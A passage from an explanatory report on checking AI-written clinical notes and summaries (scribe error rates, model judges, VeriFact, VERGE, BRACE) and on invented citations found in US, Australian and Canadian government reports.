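Errors are not independent, however. A scribe that mishears a drug name may repeat it in the history, the medication list and the plan, and a noisy recording can cause errors throughout a note. This clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer notes. The census gives some idea of the size of the effect. If its 265 or so distinct errors had fallen at random across the 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did.

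The similarity between 36% and 31.3% is not evidence that the two studies agree, because the figure derived from Asgari and colleagues covers only hallucinations, while the census also counts omissions and misplaced text. The reviewers also applied different standards.

Asgari and colleagues also reported a 3.45% omission rate. This is a share of the sentences in the transcript, because an omitted statement has no sentence in the note to count. At that rate, a consultation with 100 sentences would have three or four omissions. The 1.47% figure is a share of the sentences in the note, so adding the two would not give a total error rate.

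Several other audits report omissions as a share of all errors. *One note in three* lists this share as 54% for one commercial scribe and 83% for another (Biro and colleagues), 76% across five platforms (Anderson and colleagues), and 86% in an early test of ChatGPT (Kernberg and colleagues). In the census it was 23%. Most of that gap probably comes from the sceptical instruction, under which a suspected fabrication was four times as likely to survive as a suspected omission. A share of errors is a poor measure in any case, because it falls whenever reviewers find more errors of other kinds, even if the scribe omits just as much.

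One audit used the same unit as the census, the note. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and, according to Fox and colleagues, reported an accidental omission in 18% of them. The census found an omission in 15.4% of its notes. The figures are close, but that may be luck, because the reviewers were so different. The audit used physicians judging their own notes, while the census used models told to refute every suspected error they could.

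### Are notes written by people any better?

The census has no human-written notes, so it cannot show whether a clinic would have fewer errors without an AI scribe. Studies that do make this comparison have reached different conclusions.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits. Suki's AI scribe wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist physician wrote another from the same recording. Two reviewers assessed both notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They still preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%, apparently because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. The physicians' notes were more accurate and much more concise.

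Every author of that study discloses a tie to Suki, according to Fox and colleagues, though the hallucination result is unfavourable to the company. The 31% matches the census's headline figure only by coincidence. It comes from a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy was due to hallucinated content. By that standard, a fifth of the notes by specialists contained hallucinations, which may reflect real carelessness or may include ordinary clinical inference. The physicians had also not met the patients, so their notes may differ from those they would write in their own clinics.

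In a larger comparison, Ashok Reddy and colleagues in the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and blinded raters scored the notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reported that the AI notes were consistently lower in quality. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

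The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, people spoke with accents in two of the five recordings, there was noise in the background of one, and both speakers wore masks in one. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes did especially badly with the noise and the masks. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors in recognizing speech, which a better microphone could reduce, rather than from errors in writing the notes.

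*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) found a slight advantage for AI notes. In 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, the AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI notes were again more thorough and a little less accurate. These clinicians wrote their notes in ordinary practice, with a patient to look after, while Reddy's worked from recordings. That may explain some of the difference between the two results, though with only 18 pairs, chance could explain some of it too.

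AI scribes' notes can also be compared with those of human scribes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes scored about as well as human scribes' for adults but worse for children.

The Suki, Veterans and outpatient studies all used versions of the same rating scale, the PDQI-9, on which reviewers grade qualities such as accuracy and organisation. Its reliability is doubtful. When raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice in an older study cited by Fox and colleagues, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.07. Palm and colleagues report high agreement, but their statistic measures how close the scores are, so reviewers who give nearly every note a four or a five will show high agreement even if they disagree about which notes are better.

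Averages on such a scale can also hide a dangerous line in a note. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They rated the notes from all six as good to excellent, but none of the scribes was consistently free of errors.

Clinicians' notes also do badly under strict scrutiny. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Comparing this 100% with the census's 31.3% does not show that scribes write better notes, because the census counted a scribe's error only if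 it also survived review by a hostile panel. The result does mean that a clinician's note is an unreliable answer key for grading an AI scribe.

### Why a model judge misses what is absent

Few organisations can pay doctors to compare every note with its transcript, so many will rely on a model judge. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions. They first repaired notes until each one matched the facts in its transcript, then made a flawed copy of each with a single change. Of the 495 pairs in the main test, 293 had one fact removed from the copy and 202 had something added or altered.

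They scored a judge by how often it rated the flawed copy below the good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

A clinic never has a complete copy to compare a note with, and the results were worse on single notes. The best of the versions that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the complete ones.

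This is probably because an omission, like the childhood rash missing from the earache note, leaves no text to check. The judge has to find the fact in the transcript, decide that it matters and confirm that the note never mentions it.

Fox and colleagues told the judge to look for omissions, asked it eight times instead of once, and had software rewrite the prompt. None of these changes produced a usable detector. Giving the judge more room to reason helped somewhat, but it also improved the detection of added and altered facts, so the gap between those and omissions remained.

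Breaking the task into smaller questions helped most. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grades how important each one is. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. It costs about 45 cents a note and names the missing fact, so the doctor knows what to look for.

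A long prompt that makes the model do the same work in one go caught more, 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, and cost about 5 cents. It returns only a score, so the doctor must reread the note to find the gap.

An overall score for a document can hide a serious omission. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes an average. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging a note for any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off.

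Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. In 57 of the pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention, usually under another heading. The fact-by-fact method caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. Whether such an omission counts as an error depends on the review standard. A doctor who reads the whole note will find a penicillin allergy mentioned in the treatment plan, but one who looks only at the allergy section will miss it. The panel in the census accepted a mention anywhere in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the team examined.

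Checking for omissions also does not replace checking for fabrications. A system that checks whether each fact from the transcript appears in the note does not check for invented facts. The fact-by-fact method scored 0.66 on added or altered facts, below all eight ordinary judges. An auditor therefore needs to check the note against the record for fabrications and the record against the note for omissions.

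These rates come from notes with one planted error each. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 of the scribes' own notes from the census. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of the notes in which the panel had confirmed no errors. With a stricter cut-off, those figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel did not confirm under its sceptical instruction.

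## Checking hospital summaries against the patient's record

A summary of a hospital stay has to match everything that doctors, nurses and radiologists wrote about the patient, whereas a scribe's note has to match only one conversation. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic checker on the records of 100 patients. The typical chart held 25 notes of about 375 words each, or roughly 9,000 words, and the passage that shows a line in the summary is false may be anywhere in those notes.

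The Stanford team took the charts from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They checked the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay for the next doctor. Each patient had two versions, the original by a hospital doctor and one that a language model wrote from the notes.

### How VeriFact works

VeriFact first uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to split a summary into single statements. For example, it splits a six-sentence AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct into 30 statements, such as "The patient presented with vomiting." The model also splits every note in the chart, producing a database of short facts, each with the date and type of the note it came from.

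For each statement, the system then searches the database for the facts closest to it in meaning and wording, and keeps up to 50. The same language model, now acting as a judge, compares the statement with those facts, chooses one of three labels, and writes a reason for its choice. "Supported" means the chart confirms the whole statement. "Not supported" means the chart contradicts the statement or confirms only part of it, and "not addressed" means the chart does not mention it.

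For the man with the infected bile duct, VeriFact labelled 27 statements supported, two not supported and one not addressed. Its most useful finding was an error about why doctors put him on a breathing tube. The summary attributed this to "worsening septic shock", but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure and staff removed it soon afterwards. The shock, the tube and the procedure were all real, so a reader who only checked that each event happened would have missed the error.

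The judge receives only the facts that the search returns. When the search returned five facts per statement, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on about 71% of the single statements from AI-written summaries. With 50 facts, agreement was 88.8% and still rising when the team reached the limit of its hardware. If the search misses the note that confirms or contradicts a statement, a true statement looks unsupported and a false one may pass.

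Splitting can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions, among them an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense and is not what the summary meant. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but a sentence with one true claim and one false one still gets a single label.

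### Agreement with clinicians

Twenty-five clinicians who co-wrote the study labelled 13,290 statements using the patients' charts. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority label went into the answer key. Additional doctors settled the 478 statements on which all three disagreed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a typical AI-written summary with 28 claims, and few hospitals could spare that much clinician time for every discharge.

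The table shows the agreement between pairs of clinicians and the highest agreement between any version of VeriFact and the answer key. In the last column, "not supported" and "not addressed" count as the same label.

| Text checked | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the answer key | VeriFact, two labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| AI-written, whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
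| Doctor-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Doctor-written, whole sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. This comparison unfairly favors the software. VeriFact's figure is for sentences, but the clinicians' figure is for single claims. VeriFact is also compared with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while each clinician is compared with just one other clinician.

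A fairer benchmark is how often a single clinician matches the majority. If two clinicians agree with probability *p*, and three-way splits are rare enough to ignore, the average clinician matches the majority of three with probability (1 + *p*)/2. This is about 94% for single claims in AI-written text and 92% for sentences. VeriFact scores 88.8% on claims, which is clearly lower, and 92.7% on sentences, which is about the same. The calculation slightly favors the clinicians because each one's own vote counts toward the majority. Even so, the evidence suggests that VeriFact is at best about as good as a clinician.

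The final paper appeared in NEJM AI in December 2025. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives the paper's best agreement as 93.2%, up from 92.7% in the preprint. The paper tested more models as judges, and the released dataset has 13,070 statements instead of 13,290 (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). Neither change affects the problem with the comparison.

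### Statements that the chart does not support

Most statements in an AI-written summary match the chart, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a checker catches errors. If VeriFact's labels for the man with the infected bile duct are right, a checker that marked every statement "supported" would agree with them on 27 of the 30 statements (90%) and miss the other three.

Clinicians rarely agree on which statements are unsupported. When at least one of the three chose "not supported" for a claim in an AI-written summary, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a two-to-one vote always gives one agreeing pair out of three, or 33%, but frequent unanimous votes would have raised it far above that. Across the dataset, 3,402 statements received at least one "not supported" vote, and the published figures imply that fewer than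 one in ten of them received that vote from all three clinicians. The answer key is therefore least certain for the statements that matter most. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the review standard, because "partly supported" counts as "not supported" and clinicians may differ on how much detail the chart has to confirm.

The doctor-written summaries are harder to check because they contain many more statements that the chart cannot confirm. The doctors who wrote them had talked to patients and colleagues and could read notes that MIMIC-III lacks. On these summaries, VeriFact's agreement on single claims fell to 64.9%. Much of the fall came from confusing the two negative labels, since merging them raised agreement to 79.2%. The same confusion appears in the bile duct example. The judge labelled a history of heart-muscle disease "not supported", explaining that the chart facts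 did not mention it, which is the definition of "not addressed".

When doctors edit an AI draft before signing it, they add what they know from the bedside. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as they do so. The checker would then flag some correct additions, and doctors who see many such flags may stop reading them.

The judge can also change its verdict when the same facts are listed in a different order. In one case, it checked a statement that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the switch, but two doctors' notes gave an infection as the cause of the confusion. The judge chose "not supported" when the system listed the seven retrieved facts by relevance, but "supported" when it listed them by date, although no note gave the pill as the cause. Across the dataset, the order of the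 facts made little difference to the agreement rate, so this average can miss changes in individual verdicts.

The reasons given for verdicts need checking too. A worked example in the judge's instructions describes an HbA1c of 6.8% as "within normal range". HbA1c measures long-term blood sugar, and doctors usually diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The verdict that this patient's diabetes is not poorly controlled is defensible, but the stated reason is false.

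### A summary tool at Mount Sinai

The VeriFact researchers generated their own AI summaries for the test. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues instead examined a commercial tool used at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, builds the tool into its product. The tool is apparently the same one that Inova Health System describes in AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026).

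Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automatic detector that, like VeriFact, splits each summary into small units and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about seven in an average summary of 60 units.

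The study's weak point is its validation, which covered only five summaries. The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in them and disagreed on nine. If it errs equally often on the other summaries, the true rate is between about 8.7%, if every detector error is a false alarm, and about 14.8%, if every one is a miss. Five summaries are too few to show that it does err equally often elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the summary-writing tool makes frequent errors, but "12%" is more precise than the validation allows.

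Yesil Science writes that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated", but a detector's flag does not establish that. A detector can flag a claim because the summary tool invented it, misread a real note, or presented an old finding as current, and a hospital would fix these problems in different ways.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Recent hospital notes may repeat much of what earlier ones said, so this does not mean that 94% of the information was missing. But a fact that appears only in an unused note cannot reach the summary, and the hallucination rate does not count such omissions. A statement may also be faithful to the notes that the tool used but conflict with one that it did not.

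Clicking the button again often gave a different summary. Of 385 pairs of summaries of the same case, 32.7% were identical in wording and 37.9% in meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate if they select different facts. But approving one summary doesn't show that the next is accurate, so an auditor has to check the version the doctor actually reads. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

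Two other evaluations found that omissions were the larger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which covers a similar tool in another group of hospitals, concludes that missing information is the main challenge and is harder to detect than hallucination. It suggests that the tool's input limit may have excluded notes it needed. In a pilot covering 384 discharges, physicians reported missing information at a rate of 25%, factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The 2% is not comparable to the 11.79% because the pilot used a different tool and its figures reflect what doctors noticed while working on a draft, whereas the Mount Sinai detector checked every unit.

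### Real quotations cited for the wrong finding

A checker that gives a single verdict does not show whether the source text is missing or merely irrelevant. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its system reads a clinical note, rather than checking a summary, and decides whether the patient has any of six warning symptoms of bowel cancer or a family history of the disease. Each "yes" must come with supporting text from the note, so each is a claim with a citation.

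VERGE runs the quotation check first, comparing the cited text with the note by exact match and then by looser measures of similarity. A model judge then runs the support check using the whole note, assessing whether the passage concerns the patient rather than a relative, whether the problem is current, and whether the passage supports the finding. For a "no", the system searches the note for evidence it may have overlooked. Another model corrects claims that fail, and the system rechecks them, up to five times. Any still unresolved go to a person.

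In one case the system reported abdominal pain and cited a passage in which the patient described bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation was accurate but described rectal bleeding, not abdominal pain. Of the 367 claims that VERGE sent for correction, 222 failed the support check, while only eight cited text that could not be matched to the note. Hooman and colleagues conclude that checking the wording alone would catch only a minority of the errors that matter. The misdescribed judgments in *Farris* are consistent with this conclusion.

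However, these 367 were suspected errors, and VERGE left the label unchanged in 226 of them. Comparing the results with a clinician's labels for 4,033 pairs of notes and findings gives a better measure. Checking raised the share of reported findings that were correct from 76.4% to 84.9%, which works out to about 88 false findings instead of 153. The system still caught about 70% of the real findings. Checking corrected 98 wrong labels but made 35 correct labels wrong.

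So the two checks removed many false claims but recovered few missed ones, much as in the tests of scribes' notes. The test was also easy in one respect, because half the notes had fewer than about 300 words and VERGE never had to search a long chart. One clinician supplied all the labels, and the disagreement among VeriFact's clinicians suggests that another might have labelled some differently.

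### Testing whether a checker reads the record

A checker can score well without using all the evidence it receives. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, which are models that accept or reject a statement about a patient's chest X-ray. Each verifier receives the statement, the radiologist's report on that patient and a cited passage from Radiopaedia, a reference site. It should accept the statement only if the report agrees with it and the passage supports it.

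Suppose the statement is that the heart is not enlarged, and the cited passage supports that finding. The statement is right for a patient whose report describes a normal heart and wrong for one whose report describes an enlarged heart. A verifier that ignores the report will give the same answer for both patients.

The usual tests would not reveal this, because they remove or replace the cited passage but leave the report unchanged. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed how serious the gap is with a simple word-matching program that never received the report. The program passed those tests and scored 0.966 on the main dataset, using a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It outscored all seven public verifiers and five general language models they compared it with.

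The researchers' method, BRACE, builds examples in pairs. Some pairs keep the same statement and passage but change the report, while others keep the same report but change the passage. The researchers used these examples both to train verifiers and to test them. They set every verifier to accept 90% of properly supported examples, then counted the bad statements it accepted.

Verifiers trained with BRACE accepted an average of 24% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Versions trained without contradicted examples accepted 83%, even though they had passed the usual tests. The general language models mostly checked the report and neglected the citation, so they accepted 83% of statements that agreed with the report but cited a passage that did not support them. The BRACE-trained verifiers accepted 17% of those.

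The improvement is large, but the verifier still accepts a quarter of contradicted statements, so a person needs to check its work. Results were weakest for fractures, where some BRACE-trained verifiers did little better than chance at telling the right patient from the wrong one. An automatic labeller classified what each report said, which could have introduced errors into both training and testing. This is probably a minor concern, because two radiologists who labelled a sample agreed with the labeller almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

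A hospital could test a chart checker in the same way. It would change one fact in the chart, such as the reason for a breathing tube, leave the summary alone and see whether the verdict changes. VeriFact's agreement rate does not show whether its verdicts would change, because each summary was compared only with its own patient's chart.

### When the chart itself is wrong

All these checks assume the record is correct. VeriFact's instructions tell the judge to treat the chart as "the source of truth". Without this rule, the judge might overrule a doctor's note based on general knowledge, but the rule also lets errors in the chart pass. Suppose the man with earache, whose AI scribe invented "no known drug allergies", goes into hospital a year later. If the hospital's summary repeats the line, VeriFact will find it in the chart and label the false claim supported.

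Doctors often paste text from an earlier note into a new one, so a single such error can appear in ten notes and look like ten confirmations. VeriFact removes facts with exactly the same wording, but a slightly reworded copy remains. Chung and colleagues also point out that a correction in a newer note does not delete the error from older notes, which the search can still retrieve. VeriFact attaches a date and note type to each fact, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to the note where it first appeared. If that note is an unverified AI draft, the later copies are not additional evidence for the claim.

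AI systems that read the chart may also repeat its errors. *Mount Sinai Study* (Pennic, 2026), an article on the trade site HIT Consultant, describes a test of nine language models with more than a million prompts. The models often repeated false medical claims, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding, when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai said that the wording of a claim influences the models more than its accuracy does. The article warns that a summariser could amplify a human error in the chart or a hallucination from an earlier AI system. The false claims in this test were medical advice, which a model could in principle recognise as wrong from general medical knowledge. A false allergy entry would be harder to detect because that knowledge doesn't contradict it.

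Charts also contradict themselves. Many notes include a symptom checklist that the software fills in by default, so a note may have "denies rectal bleeding" in the checklist and a description of the bleeding a few lines above. VERGE follows a rule, developed with a physician, that the doctor's narrative outweighs the checklist. In an early version, adding this rule raised the share of real findings it caught from 71.5% to 75.5%, but the share of its reported findings that were correct fell from 70.6% to 62.5%. Later changes recovered the lost accuracy. The rule seems sensible, but any fixed rule for settling contradictions will sometimes pick the wrong statement. It also could not settle the case of the confused patient, because the conflicting explanations were all in narrative notes. In such cases, a checker would be more useful if it showed the doctor both passages instead of choosing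 one.

Gaps in the chart cause the opposite error, in which a true statement fails the check. If a patient is new to a hospital and their earlier records are missing, VeriFact would label much of an accurate history "not addressed", the same label it would give an invented one. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask the patient or obtain the missing records.

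## Invented sources in regulatory filings and government reports

In 2025, reporters and academics found invented sources in three government policy reports, from the United States, Australia and Canada. In all three cases, those responsible for the reports said that the conclusions still stood. Such reports are harder to check than a hospital discharge summary, which can be compared with one patient's chart. A policy report has to match published research in dozens of journals and books, and often nobody outside the team that wrote it has the job of opening them.

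### Seven missing studies on children's health

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s "Make America Healthy Again" commission published the US report in May 2025. It discusses why so many American children have chronic illnesses and originally cited more than 500 studies and other sources. About a week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of those sources could not be found.

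The reporters, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto, checked the contents of the cited journals, followed links, searched for titles and wrote to the supposed authors. A Google search for the exact title of one paper, on steroids for children with asthma, found only the commission's report. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, replied that she had not written the paper on adolescent mental health cited under her name.

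Such a reply is stronger evidence than a failed search, because researchers know what they have written. Asking the author doesn't work if the author is fictional too, and the first author of another of the seven papers does not seem to be a real researcher in the field.

The commission cited two of the missing papers as evidence that drug advertising had led doctors to prescribe more ADHD drugs and antidepressants to children. It cited the asthma paper for its claim that 25% to 40% of mild cases are overprescribed. Harold Farber, the paper's supposed first author, has done similar research, but only on one insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015. He told NOTUS that applying those results to the whole country in 2025 would be "a tremendous leap of faith". Citing his real paper would therefore not have supported the commission's claim.

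Other sources were real but misdescribed, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the errors. The commission cited a review of antidepressants as showing that therapy works as well as medication or better, but the review did not cover therapy. A study cited on screen time and children's sleep had tested college students.

A spokesperson for the health department called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors" and said that the substance of the report was the same, but formatting errors do not explain citations to papers that don't exist. The administration removed the seven references, and NOTUS later found new errors in an updated version. Any sentence that relied on a removed reference still needs another source or has to be removed too.

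NOTUS did not establish who or what had invented the papers. Language models typically invent plausible titles and attribute them to real researchers, but that is only circumstantial evidence that a model invented these. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told PolitiFact that without disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether such a report relies on real evidence.

### An Australian review of welfare penalties

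In the Australian case, the consulting firm Deloitte admitted using AI, and official documents show how several people missed the errors. The government hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on income support. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy, and it delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

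Three days earlier, an official had sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. The list included broken links in 11 footnotes. Most had a stray space in the address, but three led to a missing page. So someone was checking the links before publication, but only to fix the formatting. Even a more suspicious reader would have missed the worst references by checking links, because they were to books and articles cited without one.

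Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, first exposed the false references, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the department about four works. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them, a supposed study of the welfare agency Centrelink, in six footnotes, each with page numbers.

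Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from *Amato v. Commonwealth*, a case about a welfare debt. According to Deloitte's report, "Justice Davis" had ruled that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither that sentence nor the paragraphs, 25 and 26, that the report cited for it. The citation number belongs to an unrelated migration case. The report was a review of automated welfare penalties, so a reader could easily have taken the quotation as a court's ruling on what such a system may do.

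Department staff also checked the report footnote by footnote and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many of the problems were small, such as a misspelt name or a wrong report number. But staff could not find ten works, in addition to the four the journalist had named. Some of these may exist, since one was an advocacy group's policy brief that the authors said they had on file. The report was supposed to compare software with legislation, but staff noted that sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which it cited, do not exist.

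In their check, the staff passed an ombudsman's report as accurate in two footnotes but marked the same report as misnumbered in three others. Their notes cover whether each work existed and whether its details were right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. They also passed a footnote whose web address ended with the department's domain name repeated three times, joined by "+2". This looks like text someone copied from a chatbot's list of sources. Searching a document for such leftovers takes little effort, but finding one suggests only that someone used AI, not that the claim is false.

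### How Deloitte explained the errors

Deloitte gave its explanation in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, however, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten its existing summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations from a full list of sources. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. In Deloitte (2025), a letter of apology to the employment department, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

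If this is right, two tasks that hardly anyone would consider research produced a fake quotation and several fake books and articles. That is plausible for the quotation, since AI scribes also add things to the conversations they summarise. It is also plausible for an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which the report cited with the right author, journal, year and issue but the wrong title.

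The explanation fits other references less well, because a team with a complete source list should have been able to copy the right references back in. Deloitte replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on choice and responsibility in social security with her real article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, from a different journal and year. It put "Cf", which lawyers use for a source that is only comparable, before the new reference and added a second work by other authors. It replaced the six references to Crawford's Centrelink book, which had cited pages between 45 and 125, with one co-written chapter from a collection, with no page numbers. Deloitte may have been repairing a garbled list, but these changes look more like a search for new sources to support existing sentences.

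Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also disagree about when Deloitte disclosed the cause. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied in a letter the department released that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause. As with Hersh in *Fletcher*, the author's first account of what had happened was unreliable.

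### New references under the same findings

Deloitte sent the department a corrected version on 26 September, with new references and a rewritten summary of *Amato*. The firm wrote in a revised companion document, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations.

This may be true of the main findings, because Deloitte had also analysed the system's code and interviewed people who knew it. It is harder to accept for recommendations that relied on the literature. For example, Deloitte cited Carney's article to support its recommendation to develop an overall strategy for the system, with a modular design. The journalist pointed out that the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the supposed conflict "misguided" and argued that flexible modules could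 help with complex cases. Even if Deloitte is right, this shows only that the article is compatible with the recommendation, not that it is evidence for it.

Rudge made a similar objection to the corrected version as a whole. Deloitte had replaced some fake references with five to eight real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Karp (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review that the new version had fresh citation errors and that two academics doubted whether their work was relevant to the passages citing it. A further corrected version replaced that version on 3 February 2026, according to the report's publication page, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

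Rishniw had asked for the final instalment of the fee back. Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of the A$440,000 fee, less than a quarter, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release by the Australian Greens, an opposition party. The $290,000 in the title of Paoli (2025), *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, is the price of the whole report in US dollars.

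### Cost studies that nobody carried out

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador for almost C$1.6 million. The province's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* announced it on 29 May 2025. The plan includes staffing projections for 21 occupations over ten years and more than 100 recommendations. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or did not appear to exist.

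Two of the false papers were cost studies cited to support claims about how the province should spend money. One was cited for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less in the medium and long term than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing listed as an author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. The other was cited for the claim that recruiting locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, also listed as an author, said that paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

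A third invented paper was cited to support the uncontroversial claim that respiratory therapists in hospitals were under more stress during the pandemic. The link led to a real article in the cited journal but on a different subject, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted the citation.

The claims about cost are more serious. They sound like common sense and may be correct, but a government choosing between retention bonuses and recruitment needs to know how large the savings are and where someone measured them. The invented titles, which both begin with "The cost-effectiveness of", gave the impression that Canadian researchers had already measured the savings.

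Deloitte acknowledged the AI errors but said that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reported that the province asked Deloitte itself to review the entire plan. A firm that has just defended its conclusions is not well placed to find that one of them lacks support. After a resident complained, the province's accounting regulator opened an investigation into how Deloitte had used AI, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*.

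Newfoundland's workforce plan had been public for almost six months before anyone reported the false papers. In Australia it took seven weeks from delivery, and in the United States about one week. Kennedy's report was a national political event, so many people had reasons to read it closely, while few people outside the province would open a workforce plan. The delay probably depended more on how many people were motivated to read each report than on how well the errors were hidden. Newfoundland had also had a warning, because Radio-Canada had found false citations in a provincial education report that September, according to CTV News.

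### When someone can sue

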